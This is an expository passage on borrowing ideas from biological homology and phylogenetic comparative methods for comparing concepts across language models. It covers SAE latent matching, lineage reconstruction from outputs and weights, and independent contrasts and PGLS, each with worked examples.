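Geoffroy identified bones by their neighbours. For a concept, the neighbours are the parts of the model that produce it and the parts that depend on it. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared both concepts and their connections in two language models, by matching latents and then tracing a circuit. One model was Pythia-160M, a transformer, which uses attention to look back at earlier tokens. The other was Mamba-130M, which keeps a running summary of the text, called its state, and updates it at each token.

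They trained an SAE with 24,576 latents after each of Pythia's 12 layers and each of Mamba's 24. For each Pythia latent, they found the highest correlation with any Mamba latent over a million tokens. They then repeated the comparison on pairs that differed in fewer and fewer ways.

| Pythia's latents compared with | What differs | Average best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Other SAEs of the same Pythia model | SAE training | 0.806 |
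| SAEs of a Pythia model trained from another random start | SAE training and model training | 0.725 |
| SAEs of Mamba | SAE training, model training and architecture | 0.681 |
| Random dictionaries of the same size and sparsity | Everything | Below 0.2 |

The controls show that the change in architecture accounts for little of the drop in correlation from 1 to 0.681. Changing only the SAEs lowers it to 0.806. Training the model again lowers it by another 0.08, and changing the architecture by only another 0.04. That 0.04 may be slightly too small, because Mamba has twice as many dictionaries in which to find a match.

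Over a quarter of Pythia's latents had a match with a correlation above 0.95, but Wang and colleagues found that latents with correlations near 1 typically responded to a single token. Heap and colleagues found that SAEs of untrained models produce such latents too, which a random dictionary does not control for. Latents for more complex concepts mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, because two latents can respond to the same theme but respond most strongly to different examples of it.

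A fixed similarity threshold would therefore favour simple concepts. To correct for this, Wang and colleagues subtracted each latent's best correlation in the retrained Pythia model from its best correlation in Mamba. The difference was less than 0.05 in either direction for more than 60% of latents. They could not identify any latent specific to one architecture, since a low correlation might only mean the concept was complex.

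They then examined induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. If a passage mentions "Marie Curie" and "Marie" appears again later, a model tends to predict "Curie" next. In a transformer, one attention head stores information about "Marie" at the position of "Curie". When "Marie" appears again, another head finds that position and copies "Curie" into the prediction.

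To find Mamba's version, Wang and colleagues replaced individual parts of its computation with the corresponding parts from its computation on an altered text, and measured how much the prediction worsened. The state in layer 17 mattered most. The important information entered that state one token after "Curie", where a short convolution (an operation that combines a few neighbouring tokens) had brought "Marie" and "Curie" together. Wang and colleagues call this delay "off-by-one" and do not know why it occurs.

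Both models store a pair of neighbouring tokens and look it up later, so the circuits match as algorithms. They do not match part by part, because Mamba has no attention heads and stores the pair at a different position. As with wings and forelimbs, a claim that the circuits are the same has to specify the level at which they match.

The case also shows that similar connectivity cannot establish inheritance. Neither model descends from the other, so Mamba did not inherit its induction circuit from a transformer. Independent learning or common data could explain the similarity, since both models were trained on the same text, the Pile, with the same tokenizer. The comparison was qualitative, and it replaced whole states and inputs instead of single latents. Checking whether a matched pair of latents has the same role in both circuits has been proposed but not yet done.

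### Continuity through training checkpoints

Remane accepted a series of intermediate forms as evidence of homology. Developers can produce such a series for a model by saving copies of it, called checkpoints, at any point during training. A researcher could use these to follow a concept from an ancestor through the fine-tuning of each descendant. If two descendants have the concept and their common ancestor lacks it, they acquired it separately, however similar their latents are.

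Researchers have followed latents through the training of single models. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders on two or three checkpoints of the same model at once. They wanted to know which latents help a model choose a verb that agrees with its subject. For each latent, they estimated the effect of switching it off at each checkpoint, then divided by the total for all the checkpoints. The result is the share of the latent's effect that belongs to each one. These are some of the latents from Pythia 1B:

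| What the latent responds to | After 1 billion tokens | After 4 billion | After 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words containing "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| "man", as a word or part of one | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |

Detectors for particular pieces of words tended to fade, and detectors for grammatical categories replaced them. This shift continued after 4 billion tokens, when the model's accuracy had already levelled off above 90%.

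The continuity test can go wrong, as with the "man" latent, which seems to disappear after 4 billion tokens and then return. But the scores measure how much the model relies on the latent for verb agreement, so the model may have represented the word throughout and briefly stopped using it for this task. The lengths of the latent's decoder vectors at the three checkpoints would help distinguish this from a real disappearance.

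Latents can also merge. Bayazit and colleagues found that early in training, BLOOM, a multilingual model, had separate detectors for individual languages, such as one for the main verb in English. Later, detectors that work across several languages replaced many of these. Several latents in an early checkpoint would therefore correspond to one in a late checkpoint, and they would fail the conjunction test even though the late model developed from the early one.

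To follow a latent through training, a researcher must be able to recognise it at each checkpoint. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) fits one dictionary to all the checkpoints, which avoids having to match separate dictionaries and lets a latent keep the same index even if it appears or fades during training. But this continuity comes partly from the method, and false sharing is possible here too, so a researcher should also check how much the direction of a latent's decoder vector changes between checkpoints.

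Similar timing is weak evidence of common descent, because two unrelated models could go through the same stages of concept formation. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2026) found in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* that most latents begin to form around one particular point in training and that more complex ones come later.

Models that began from separate random weights have no common ancestor in which a shared concept could have formed, so they cannot have inherited it from one through the weights. Testing for such inheritance in fine-tuned models requires checkpoints that many companies do not publish.

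### Changing the interpretation method

Wang and colleagues repeated their comparison with TopK SAEs, but a stronger check would use no dictionary. A researcher could average each model's activations over passages about tides, subtract the average over similar passages about something else, and check whether the resulting direction matches the latent's direction in both models.

In Cárdenas Piepereit's study, changing the measure reversed one result. He compared how trained and untrained versions of Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5 represent a set of words.

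| Measure, for middle layers | Trained models | Untrained models |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.013 to 0.015 | 0.81 to 0.82 |
| Neighbour overlap | 0.18 to 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.06 |

Training almost eliminated the similarity as measured by CKA, but increased it several times over as measured by neighbour overlap. He suggests that a few very large values in the trained models' activations dominate CKA, so he relied on neighbour overlap.

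That explanation is plausible, but he acknowledges that he chose the measure after seeing the results. Neighbour overlap also did not always favour trained models in Usama and Chang's results. A researcher who plans to change the method should decide beforehand which methods to use and what would count as agreement.

Agreement between methods is also weaker evidence when the methods share assumptions. An SAE and a difference of averages both represent concepts as straight directions, so both could miss a concept that lies on a curve. If a match disappears when the method changes, the models may still share the concept, since the new method may just be worse at finding it.

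### Where the analogy breaks

Homology depends on inheritance, and it is debatable whether artificial networks have any. In *Measuring Neural Network Similarity*, Kist (2026) treats ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, two image networks that differ mainly in depth, as homologous. He treats convolutional networks and vision transformers as convergent, because they classify images by different means. He calls these analogies "conceptual rather than literal", because networks do not evolve through inheritance as species do. He also proposes family trees of network designs based on structural similarity, but such trees could not independently test whether a similarity came from descent.

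This view is reasonable for designs, which engineers copy as ideas, and for models trained from separate random starts. It does not fit fine-tuned models, because each begins with a copy of all its parent's weights and therefore all its parent's concepts. This inheritance is more direct than in animals, whose embryos have to build each organ again.

Fine-tuned models, however, do not resemble one another quite as biological relatives do. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined the family trees of models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. Related models had much more similar descriptions than unrelated ones, but siblings (models fine-tuned from the same parent) were more alike than parent and child. If each copy changed independently, siblings should differ more from each other than from their parent. Perhaps developers often make the same kinds of change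 to a popular model. The study compared the terms in the models' published descriptions, so it does not show that their concepts follow the same pattern. If they do, siblings will often share concepts that their parent lacks, and a researcher who checks only whether two models are related will mistake these for inherited concepts.

Models can also have several sources. Developers merge models by combining their weights, and they train one model on the output of another, which is a form of distillation. Biology has partial counterparts in hybrids and in genes that pass between species of bacteria. Distillation fits the comparison less well, because a concept can pass from one model to another without any copying of weights. DeepSeek's Qwen-based model got its weights from one company and its reasoning text from another. If it learned a concept from that text, the concept has a source in the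 model's lineage, but no series of checkpoints leads back to that source.

Shared training data has no exact counterpart in biology. The closest is a shared environment, which can favour a trait such as wings but doesn't supply a copy of it. Training text can contain the pattern itself, as it did with the number frequencies. To separate the effect of shared data from that of shared descent, researchers would need both related models trained on different text and unrelated models trained on the same text.

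## How is it known which models descend from which?

The congruence test checks whether the models that have a concept form one lineage, so it needs a family tree of the models studied. That tree must be built from evidence other than the concepts being tested, just as biologists compare anatomical traits against trees built from gene sequences. For AI models, this evidence can come from developers' records, the models' outputs or their weights.

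### What developers declare

Hugging Face lets developers name the model they started from and say whether theirs is a fine-tuned version, an adapter (a small set of added weights), a quantized copy (one with less precise weights) or a merge of models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* collected these declarations for 1.86 million models. Some of the resulting family trees are nearly 40 generations deep.

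A child model's listed licence differed from its parent's in 15% of about 320,000 recorded links, and its listed task differed in 23% of cases. Most changes ran in one direction, such as from support for many languages to English only. This may help to explain why siblings resemble each other more than they resemble their parent.

The main weakness of the records is that declaring a parent is optional and nobody verifies the declarations. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier finding that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face document no parent. Some of those models were trained from scratch and have no parent to document, but the records don't show which ones.

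### Comparing outputs

Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, borrowed a measure of relatedness from population genetics. They treat a prompt as a gene and the possible next tokens as its alleles, the variants of that gene. A model then resembles a population in which each allele has a certain frequency. The similarity between models A and B is

S(A, B) = Σ Pᴬ(a|g) Pᴮ(a|g) / √(Σ Pᴬ(a|g)² × Σ Pᴮ(a|g)²)

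where Pᴬ(a|g) is how often A continues prompt g with token a, and each sum covers all prompts and tokens. The distance between the models is −log S. For example, suppose that A continues a single prompt with "sea" 80% of the time and "moon" 20%, while B does so 60% and 40% of the time. Their similarity is 0.56 / √(0.68 × 0.52) = 0.94, and their distance is 0.06.

Yax and colleagues recommend 128 prompts, with 32 samples for each. Their prompts are excerpts from maths or code datasets. To compare models with different tokenizers, they use the first four characters of each continuation instead of the first token.

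An algorithm called neighbour joining then turns the distances into a tree:

1. For every pair of models i and j, compute Q(i, j) = (n − 2)d(i, j) − rᵢ − rⱼ, where n is the number of models, d is distance and rᵢ is the sum of i's distances to all the others.
2. Join the pair with the lowest Q at a new branching point u.
3. Replace the pair with u, whose distance to any other model k is (d(i, k) + d(j, k) − d(i, j))/2, and repeat.

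Subtracting rᵢ and rⱼ corrects for models that have changed a lot and are therefore far from all the others. Suppose A and B share one branching point, C and D share another, and B and D have changed much more than A and C.

| Pair | Distance | Q |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5 | −24 |
| C and D | 5 | −24 |
| A and C | 3 | −22 |
| A and D | 6 | −22 |
| B and C | 6 | −22 |
| B and D | 9 | −22 |

A and C are the closest pair, but neighbour joining correctly pairs A with B and C with D.

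Yax and colleagues tested this method on five descendants of Mistral 7B with published ancestry, and it produced the correct tree from maths prompts. With code prompts, the branching was still right but the root was in the wrong place. This is a small test, since there are only 15 ways to connect five models in a branching tree without a root. The researchers also applied the method to 111 open and 45 closed models, which mostly clustered by family. But neighbour joining, the algorithm that builds the tree, puts every model at the tip of a branch, so Mistral 7B appears beside its own descendants instead of above them.

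In *LLM DNA*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compare the meaning of models' whole responses. They give each model 600 prompts, convert the responses to vectors with a separate embedding model, and compress the result into one short vector per model. They tested this on 83 pairs of models that Hugging Face lists as related and 83 random pairs that they treated as unrelated. A classifier trained on most of these pairs classified 92% of the remaining pairs correctly, compared with 74% for PhyloLM and 59% for assuming that models from the same organisation are related.

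The test is fairly easy because two models picked at random usually have little in common. A harder test would be to identify which of several similar base models a given model came from. The distances are also a poor measure of how much training separates two models. Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B Instruct on 10 maths examples moved its vector by 0.69, while 10,000 examples moved it by only 0.80.

### When shared data looks like descent

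PhyloLM's tree partly mixed the OPT, Pythia and Falcon families. None of these families descends from another, but Yax and colleagues note that OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models were trained on versions of the same web crawl.

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) measured this effect directly in *TokenPrint*. They gave 250 prompts to 32 open models with documented histories and compared the 20 tokens each model ranked highest at a layer near its output. The scores below exclude the overlap expected from shared vocabulary alone.

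| Relationship | Pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Same training data, separate weights | 3 | 0.35 |
| A model and the base it was fine-tuned from | 3 | 0.33 |
| Same family, different size | 36 | 0.28 |
| Same developer, next generation | 30 | 0.25 |
| No documented relationship | 418 | 0.17 |

Models that shared only training data were as similar as models that shared weights. The top two rows contain just three pairs each, but other models trained on the same text support the result. When the researchers compared final outputs, RWKV, a recurrent network from another organisation, was as similar to the Pythia models as those models were to one another.

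Training on another model's text causes similar confusion. DeepSeek has fine-tuned several Qwen and Llama models on text from its larger model, R1. Wu, Zhao and Chen tested five of these, and their method ranked the correct base first for only one and second for the other four. The closest match to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen version was the 32-billion-parameter one, which began from different weights but had the same teacher. It scored 0.47 and the correct base scored 0.46, so this case shows that the method can't separate base from teacher. The gap is too small to show that the teacher matters more.

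A tree based on outputs is therefore a poor choice for the congruence test. Models trained on the same data can appear in it as relatives, and separating shared data from common descent is one of the test's purposes. The tree is also not fully independent of the concepts being tested, since they affect what a model writes. Building the tree from prompts on an unrelated subject would reduce this second problem. For example, a political latent could be tested against a tree built from maths prompts.

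### Comparing weights

Two models trained from separate random starts have unrelated weights, even if they learn from the same text. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so similar weights are much more direct evidence of descent than shared concepts are. The comparison covers billions of weights, so any single concept probably has little effect on it.

Bin Adil and Aamir built modelDNA to compare a model with a list of possible ancestors. It samples weights from the same positions in each model and combines four measurements, including how widely the weights vary in each layer and the cosine between the sampled weights. They tested it on 15 models and 8 possible ancestors, taking the correct answers from the developers' documentation. It identified the right parent for all 13 models in the main test, and none of 107 wrong pairings passed its threshold.

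The other two models were known hard cases. One was SOLAR-10.7B, which its developers made by extending a 32-layer model to 48 layers. The tool found no match because it cannot yet align models with different numbers of layers. A missing link in a tree built this way is therefore weak evidence that two models are unrelated.

As with latents, a similarity score for weights means little without a baseline. In 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight statistics from Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied that its model derived from Alibaba's. Bin Adil and Aamir write that people argued over the number for days until someone compared it with scores for unrelated models, which were roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

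Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, tested whether weights can separate descent from distillation. Many networks consist of blocks that each add a correction to their input. For each block, Thakur and Khoury multiply its output and input weight matrices:

M = W_out W_in

Training gives M a large component along the identity matrix I, even in unrelated models. They remove it:

R = M − (tr(M)/d) I

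where tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries and d is the width of the matrix. The score is the average cosine between the R matrices of matching blocks. It is 1 for identical models and near 0 for independent ones.

Researchers tested one method for detecting descent on 45 pairs of small language models. The lowest score for a true descendant was 0.855, after they had removed 70% of its weights. The highest score for an unrelated pair was 0.004. Student models trained from fresh weights to imitate a teacher model averaged 0.002, even though distillation had made their predictions more like the teacher's.

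The method also worked on public models. Llama 2 7B scored above 0.99 with two of its descendants and 0.336 with CodeLlama, which had much more further training. Seven independent models of the same design scored at most 0.0004. Reordering the units inside a block to disguise a copied model doesn't change the score, but the method only works for models with the same depth and width.

### Finding the parent

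Thakur and Khoury's score is the same in both directions, so it can show that two models are related but not which came first. The congruence test also requires knowing the direction, because a child model cannot pass a concept to its parent.

*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) presents MoTHer, a method that builds a directed tree of models from their weights. It links models with similar weights and uses the number of extreme values in each model's weights to determine which is the parent. An algorithm then finds the tree that best fits these two measures overall, with exactly one parent for every model except the root. The models must first be sorted into families, or the algorithm would connect unrelated models in a single wrong tree.

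*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) retested MoTHer on 176 language models from 16 families. MoTHer's rule for telling parent from child was right for 74% of parent–child pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, and it found the root of only 3 families.

One method for telling which of two models is the parent uses a third model from the same family as a witness. Suppose the parent's weights are at (0, 0), and fine-tuning moves one child to (1, 0) and the witness to (0, 1). From the parent, the directions to the other two models are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. From the child, the directions are (−1, 0) and (−1, 1), with a cosine of 0.71, because both include reversing the child's fine-tuning. The model with the lower cosine is probably the parent. This rule was right 95.3% of the time with one witness and 99.4% with all available witnesses.

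Nearly all of those families consisted of one base model and its direct descendants, so the result is limited evidence about deeper trees. The researchers did correctly order the models in five chains they had trained themselves, each with three successive fine-tuning stages. They checked their answers for the public models against Hugging Face's records, so errors in those records would affect the accuracy figures.

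Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, inferred the direction of descent without using the models' weights. Their method, TRACE-Edge, measures the probability that each model assigns to example answers from the tasks used in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raises this probability, and later descendants tend to keep some of the increase.

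Suppose a base model is fine-tuned on maths to make model G, and G is fine-tuned on translation to make model C. Compared with G, C has improved only at translation. Compared with the base model, it has improved at both tasks, so G is the more likely parent. For a possible parent F and child C, the score is

s(F→C) = δ₁ − max(δ₂, |δ_min|)

where the δ values are C's gains over F in average log-probability on each task. δ₁ and δ₂ are the two largest gains, and δ_min is the smallest or most negative. If each round of fine-tuning adds 2, s is 2 for G and 0 for the base model. Swapping G and C gives −2. TRACE-Edge then finds the directed tree with the highest total score.

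On 25 small trees, TRACE-Edge identified the right parent 74% of the time when the researchers tested the models on the fine-tuning examples, and 56% of the time on new examples of the same tasks. Choosing at random would be right about 17% of the time in most of the trees. A method based on output similarity scored 62% and 51% on the same two tests, though it needed to know the root to orient its links. TRACE-Edge was also given the root, along with a list of all the tasks, which an outsider often won't have. Weight distances recovered every link in these trees, but not the links' directions, so they are a better starting point when the weights are public.

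| Evidence | Does it show direction? | Does it separate descent from distillation? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face records | Yes, as declared | Only if developers say so |
| PhyloLM, LLM DNA and TokenPrint | No | No |
| TRACE-Edge | Yes, if the tasks are known | Not tested |
| modelDNA | Only by assuming that the listed bases came first | In principle, because it compares weights |
| MoTHer | Yes, but often wrongly | In principle, because it compares weights |
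| Witness Overlap | Yes, within a known family | Not by itself, because it assumes the models are related |
| Thakur and Khoury's score | No | Yes, in tests on small models |

### Merges and distillation

In a tree, every model has at most one parent, but a merged model has two or more. Suppose P is a base model, Q is P fine-tuned on medical text, R is P fine-tuned on legal text, and M is the average of Q's and R's weights. A tree can show M as a child of Q or of R. Each tree is correct about part of M's ancestry, but the two can give different counts of how often a concept arose.

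| Concept | Models that have it | Origins if M's parent is Q | Origins if M's parent is R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A medical concept | Q and M | 1 | 2 |
| A legal concept | R and M | 2 | 1 |

One inherited concept will look as if it arose twice, whichever tree the researcher picks. Drawing M with two parents fixes this, since each concept then needs only one origin. But it also makes the congruence test easier to pass, because M could have inherited a concept from either parent.

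Researchers can sometimes recover a merged model's parents from its weights. Most merging methods roughly take a weighted average, so Bin Adil and Aamir look for the mixture of candidate parents that best reproduces the merged weights. For Monarch-7B, a merge of three models, they estimated proportions of 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, close to the published 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. But the estimates depend on having the right candidates. When they left out another model's true parent, the method gave a weight of 0.44 to one of that model's grandparents.

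Distillation leaves no link between the models' weights if the student starts from random weights. If the student starts from an existing model, a weight comparison identifies that model but not the teacher. For example, it would link DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B to Qwen3 8B, but not to the DeepSeek model that generated the reasoning text used to train it.

One solution would be to draw two kinds of arrow, one for copied weights and one for training on another model's text. A researcher could then test a concept against the weight links alone and treat the text links as a rival explanation. Two models with similar outputs but unrelated weights would be good candidates for a text link, though shared training data could also explain the similarity. Nobody has yet used such a diagram to test the origin of a latent.

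### Closed models

Outsiders cannot run any of the weight tests on closed models, and they usually can't check what data a developer used. They can still compare outputs, but this is also harder with closed models because chat services add hidden text to prompts, so two models may not be answering the same prompt. Yax and colleagues could submit plain text for the model to continue with only 14 of the 45 closed models in PhyloLM. Google's PaLM and Gemini models appeared on the same branch, which could reflect shared data, but the outputs could not confirm this.

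Outsiders can't train SAEs or crosscoders on closed models because they have no access to the activations. But a closed model can still affect a comparison between open ones. If two open models with unrelated weights were both trained on text from the same closed model, a concept they share could look as if each had learned it independently. To rule this out, researchers would need developers to disclose which models generated their training text.

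A closed model's weights could also descend from an open model's. The developer could let an outside auditor check this with a test such as Thakur and Khoury's and publish only the score. This would reveal shared ancestry without releasing the weights, but it would not reveal whether the model was trained on a teacher model's outputs.

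## How many independent models stand behind a shared concept?

Suppose a researcher finds a tide concept in eight models, and a family tree shows that five of them were fine-tuned from the same base model. Those five probably inherited the concept, so the eight findings provide fewer than eight independent pieces of evidence that models tend to learn about tides. Biologists have the same problem with related species and developed phylogenetic comparative methods to handle it. Using these methods to compare concepts is only a proposal, since nobody appears to have applied them to latents in published work.

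Felsenstein (1985), in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, pointed out that studies of how two traits vary together across species usually treated each species as a separate data point. He gave the example of eight species that form four pairs of close relatives. A regression on eight points has six degrees of freedom, but these species provide little more information than four independent points, so the effective number is about two. Using six makes the relationship appear significant too often.

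Felsenstein's worst case was 40 species in two groups of 20. He simulated two traits that evolved independently of each other, and an ordinary regression still found a significant relationship between them, although neither group showed one on its own. The relationship appeared because the groups had different averages, and a straight line can always pass through two points. He calculated that the 40 species were equivalent to about three independent ones.

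Switching to rank correlation or choosing species at random leaves nearly the same weakness. If two species each give rise to 100 almost identical daughter species, a random sample of 50 still contains only two kinds of animal. Fifty models chosen at random from Hugging Face would have the same problem if most of them came from a few popular base models.

### Independent contrasts

Felsenstein's solution was to analyse the differences between relatives, which he called contrasts, instead of the trait values themselves. Two sister species differ only because of what happened after they split, so the difference between them is independent of the difference between any other pair of sister species.

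Suppose a researcher has four models that descend from one base model through two intermediate models. A and B come from the first intermediate model, and C and D come from the second. The researcher wants to know whether models with a stronger concept of tides also have a stronger concept of the moon.

| Model | Strength of the tide concept | Strength of the moon concept |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 |
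| B | 3 | 2 |
| C | 9 | 12 |
| D | 11 | 10 |

The ordinary correlation is 0.88. To compute the contrasts, the researcher also needs branch lengths, which represent how much change to expect along each branch. Here the branches to the four models have length 2, and those to the two intermediate models have length 7.

1. Subtract one sister from the other. A − B is −2 for tides and 2 for the moon, and C − D gives the same result.
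2. Replace each pair with an estimate of its parent. This is an average that gives more weight to the sister on the shorter branch. The branches are equal here, so the estimates are 2 and 3 for the first parent and 10 and 11 for the second.
3. Lengthen the branch leading to each parent, because the average is only an estimate. The extra length is v₁v₂/(v₁ + v₂), where v₁ and v₂ are the lengths of the sisters' branches. That is 4/4 = 1, so each 7 becomes 8.
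4. Subtract one parent from the other, which gives −8 for both concepts.
5. Divide each difference by the square root of the combined length of its two branches. That is √4 = 2 for the sisters and √16 = 4 for the parents.

| Contrast | Tides | Moon |
|---|---|---|
| A − B | −1 | 1 |
| C − D | −1 | 1 |
| First parent − second parent | −2 | −2 |

The direction of each subtraction is arbitrary, so the correlation uses distances from zero instead of from the mean. The correlation is (−1 − 1 + 4)/(1 + 1 + 4) = 0.33. Most of the original 0.88 came from the difference between the two halves of the family.

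The last step assumes that traits change by Brownian motion, a random walk in which a value is as likely to rise as to fall and its variance grows in proportion to branch length. LibreTexts' *Estimating Rates using Independent Contrasts* explains that the unscaled differences are independent whenever lineages evolve separately, and that the Brownian motion assumption is needed only to put them on a common scale. Its formula omits the square root, but its text correctly describes dividing by the standard deviation.

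### Least squares and Pagel's lambda

Phylogenetic generalised least squares (PGLS) makes the same correction within a regression:

y = a + bx + e

Ordinary regression assumes that the errors e are independent. PGLS gives them a covariance matrix V based on the tree. The entry for two models is the length of the path they share from the root, and the diagonal entry for each model is the full length of its path.

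| V | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 9 | 7 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 7 | 9 |

The estimates of a and b are then

(XᵀV⁻¹X)⁻¹XᵀV⁻¹y

where X has a column of ones and a column of x values. For the four models, ordinary regression gives a slope of 0.88 and PGLS gives 0.33. Contrasts also give 0.33, because the two methods are equivalent under Brownian motion.

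Uyeda, Zenil-Ferguson and Pennell (2018), in *Rethinking phylogenetic comparative methods*, stress that ordinary regression requires only the errors to be independent, not the data. If the tide concept accounted for everything that related models' moon concepts had in common, ordinary regression would be fine even for close relatives.

Pagel's lambda (λ) adjusts the strength of the correction by multiplying every off-diagonal entry of V. A λ of 1 leaves V unchanged, and a λ of 0 turns PGLS back into ordinary regression. With a λ of 0.5, each 7 in the table becomes 3.5 and the slope is 0.75. Researchers usually estimate λ from the data to measure how much shared ancestry explains the variation between species. In *Leveraging comparative phylogenetics for evolutionary medicine* (Mellon, Sterner and colleagues, 2025), for example, a model with λ best fit the differences in cancer rates among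 mammals.

### Eight models with the evidence of four

The same reasoning gives an effective number of models. If n models all have the same pairwise correlation ρ, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. On a tree, ρ is the proportion of two models' paths that they share. If the five fine-tuned models share 90% of their paths, they count as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.9), or about 1.1 models. With the three unrelated models, the total is about 4.1. Adding more fine-tuned versions of the same base would make almost no difference, because even an unlimited number of them would count as only 1/0.9, or 1.11.

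The total of 4.1 assumes that the researcher gives each of the five near-copies less weight than the other three models. In a plain average over all eight, the near-copies dominate and the effective number falls to about 2.5. A figure such as "75% of models have this concept" is a plain average, so it is weaker evidence than even the corrected count of 4.1 suggests.

The three other models may not be fully independent either. Some evidence comes from panels of language models that judge other models' answers. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that the errors of 21 judge configurations had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, which made the panel worth about 2.6 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven families were worth about two independent ones. If a correlation of 0.34 also applied to concepts in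 unrelated models, the eight models would be worth about 2.0 independent models instead of 4.1. But these studies measured errors in particular judging tasks, and concepts could be more or less correlated than errors.

The effective number of independent models also depends on the question. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that a panel of 32 models was equivalent to 2.0 to 2.2 independent judges when measured by whether each judgment was right or wrong, and to 2.3 to 3.8 when measured by errors in the distribution of labels. A researcher would similarly need separate estimates for a tide concept and a refusal concept.

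### Counting origins

When a concept is either present or absent in each model, the researcher can count how many times it arose on the tree, as biologists do with wings. Here are some possible results for the same eight models, assuming that the five relatives were each fine-tuned directly from the base.

| Models that have the concept | Share of the eight | Fewest possible origins |
|---|---|---|
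| All eight | 100% | 4 |
| Only the five relatives | 63% | 1 |
| Only the three unrelated models | 38% | 3 |
| Two of the relatives, but not their base | 25% | 2 |

Finding a concept in only three unrelated models is better evidence that models learned it independently than finding it in five related models.

Assuming the fewest possible origins can undercount them. Felsenstein warned that if two sister lineages acquire the same trait separately, this method will place one change in their common ancestor. That mistake could be common with models fine-tuned from the same base, but a researcher can often examine the base directly. Biologists usually have to infer an ancestor's traits, and Harmon (2019), in *Phylogenetic Comparative Methods*, lists this inference among the problems that data from living species alone cannot solve.

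Models can also form the same concept separately but from a common cause. If three unrelated models learned about tides from the same almanac, each formed the concept on its own, but all three relied on one document.

### One event on one branch

Uyeda and colleagues mainly object that these methods correct for gradual change but not for a single large event. They simulated two groups of species with two unrelated traits, and added one sudden jump in both traits, with unrelated sizes, on the branch leading to one of the groups. The larger the jumps tended to be, the more often independent contrasts produced a significant relationship between the traits. PGLS has the same weakness, and estimating λ doesn't help because the problem occurs both at λ = 0 and at λ = 1.

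The four models show why. Suppose a change to the second intermediate model added 40 to the strength of both concepts, so that C and D now have tide strengths of 49 and 51 and moon strengths of 52 and 50. The A − B and C − D contrasts stay the same, but the contrast between the parents becomes −12 for both concepts. The correlation is now (−1 − 1 + 144)/(1 + 1 + 144) = 0.97, which would be significant in a standard test (p ≈ 0.03). Tide and moon still have opposite signs in two of the three contrasts, but the third contrast is large enough to outweigh them.

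AI companies often change several things at once. Suppose a laboratory introduces new training data, a new tokenizer and new post-training in one generation of models, and every model descended from that generation has a certain concept that no earlier model has. All three changes then correlate perfectly with the concept, and correcting for the family tree can't show which of them caused it. Studying more descendants won't help, because they all inherit the results of the same event. Studying models from other laboratories that made only one of the changes would help, as would training small models with one change at a time.

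The problem is easiest to see with traits that are either present or absent. All mammals, and only mammals, produce milk and have the mammalian middle-ear bones. Each trait arose once, on the same branch, yet Mark Pagel's widely used test gives strong evidence that they evolved together. Uyeda and colleagues worked out why. Let t be the length of that branch and T the total length of the tree, and assume that each trait arose exactly once.

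- If the traits are independent, the probability that both arose on that branch is (t/T)².
- If one trait always brings the other with it, the probability is t/T.

The second explanation is therefore favoured by a factor of T/t, which is 20 if t is 1 and T is 20. Adding more animals that have neither trait could raise both T and the factor to 200, even though milk and the ear bones still arose only once each.

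Uyeda and colleagues don't consider the test's answer completely unreasonable. If two traits were chosen without knowing where they occur, it would be a striking coincidence for both to change on the same branch and nowhere else. But researchers often choose traits because they distinguish a particular group. An interpretability researcher might likewise notice a latent that occurs in only one family of models, and then test whether it is related to that family's tokenizer.

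Gardner and Organ (2021), in *Evolutionary Sample Size and Consilience in Phylogenetic Comparative Analysis*, make the same criticism using hair and mammary glands. In their simulations, some other statistical models were less likely to produce this error, but still produced it when there were few independent changes. They recommend that studies include as many independent changes as possible and look for other kinds of evidence. A study of AI models could use families in which the tokenizer changed several times while other things stayed the same.

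Another test compares the proposed cause with the possibility that one lineage is just unusual. Uyeda and colleagues did this with data on 22 lizard species, which an earlier study had used to link muscle composition to how lizards escape predators. Much of the pattern came from horned lizards, which are unusual in many other ways. When the statistical model also allowed for unexplained shifts on particular branches of the evolutionary tree, escape behaviour still had some support as an explanation, but less than the original analysis suggested.

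### Assumptions that few studies check

*Shedding light on the 'dark side' of phylogenetic comparative methods* (Cooper, Thomas and FitzJohn, 2016) lists three main assumptions behind independent contrasts: the tree has the right branching order, its branch lengths are correct, and traits change by Brownian motion. PGLS makes the same assumptions. Most studies that use contrasts do not mention testing these assumptions. Harmon writes that treating the tree as free of error is "almost never justified".

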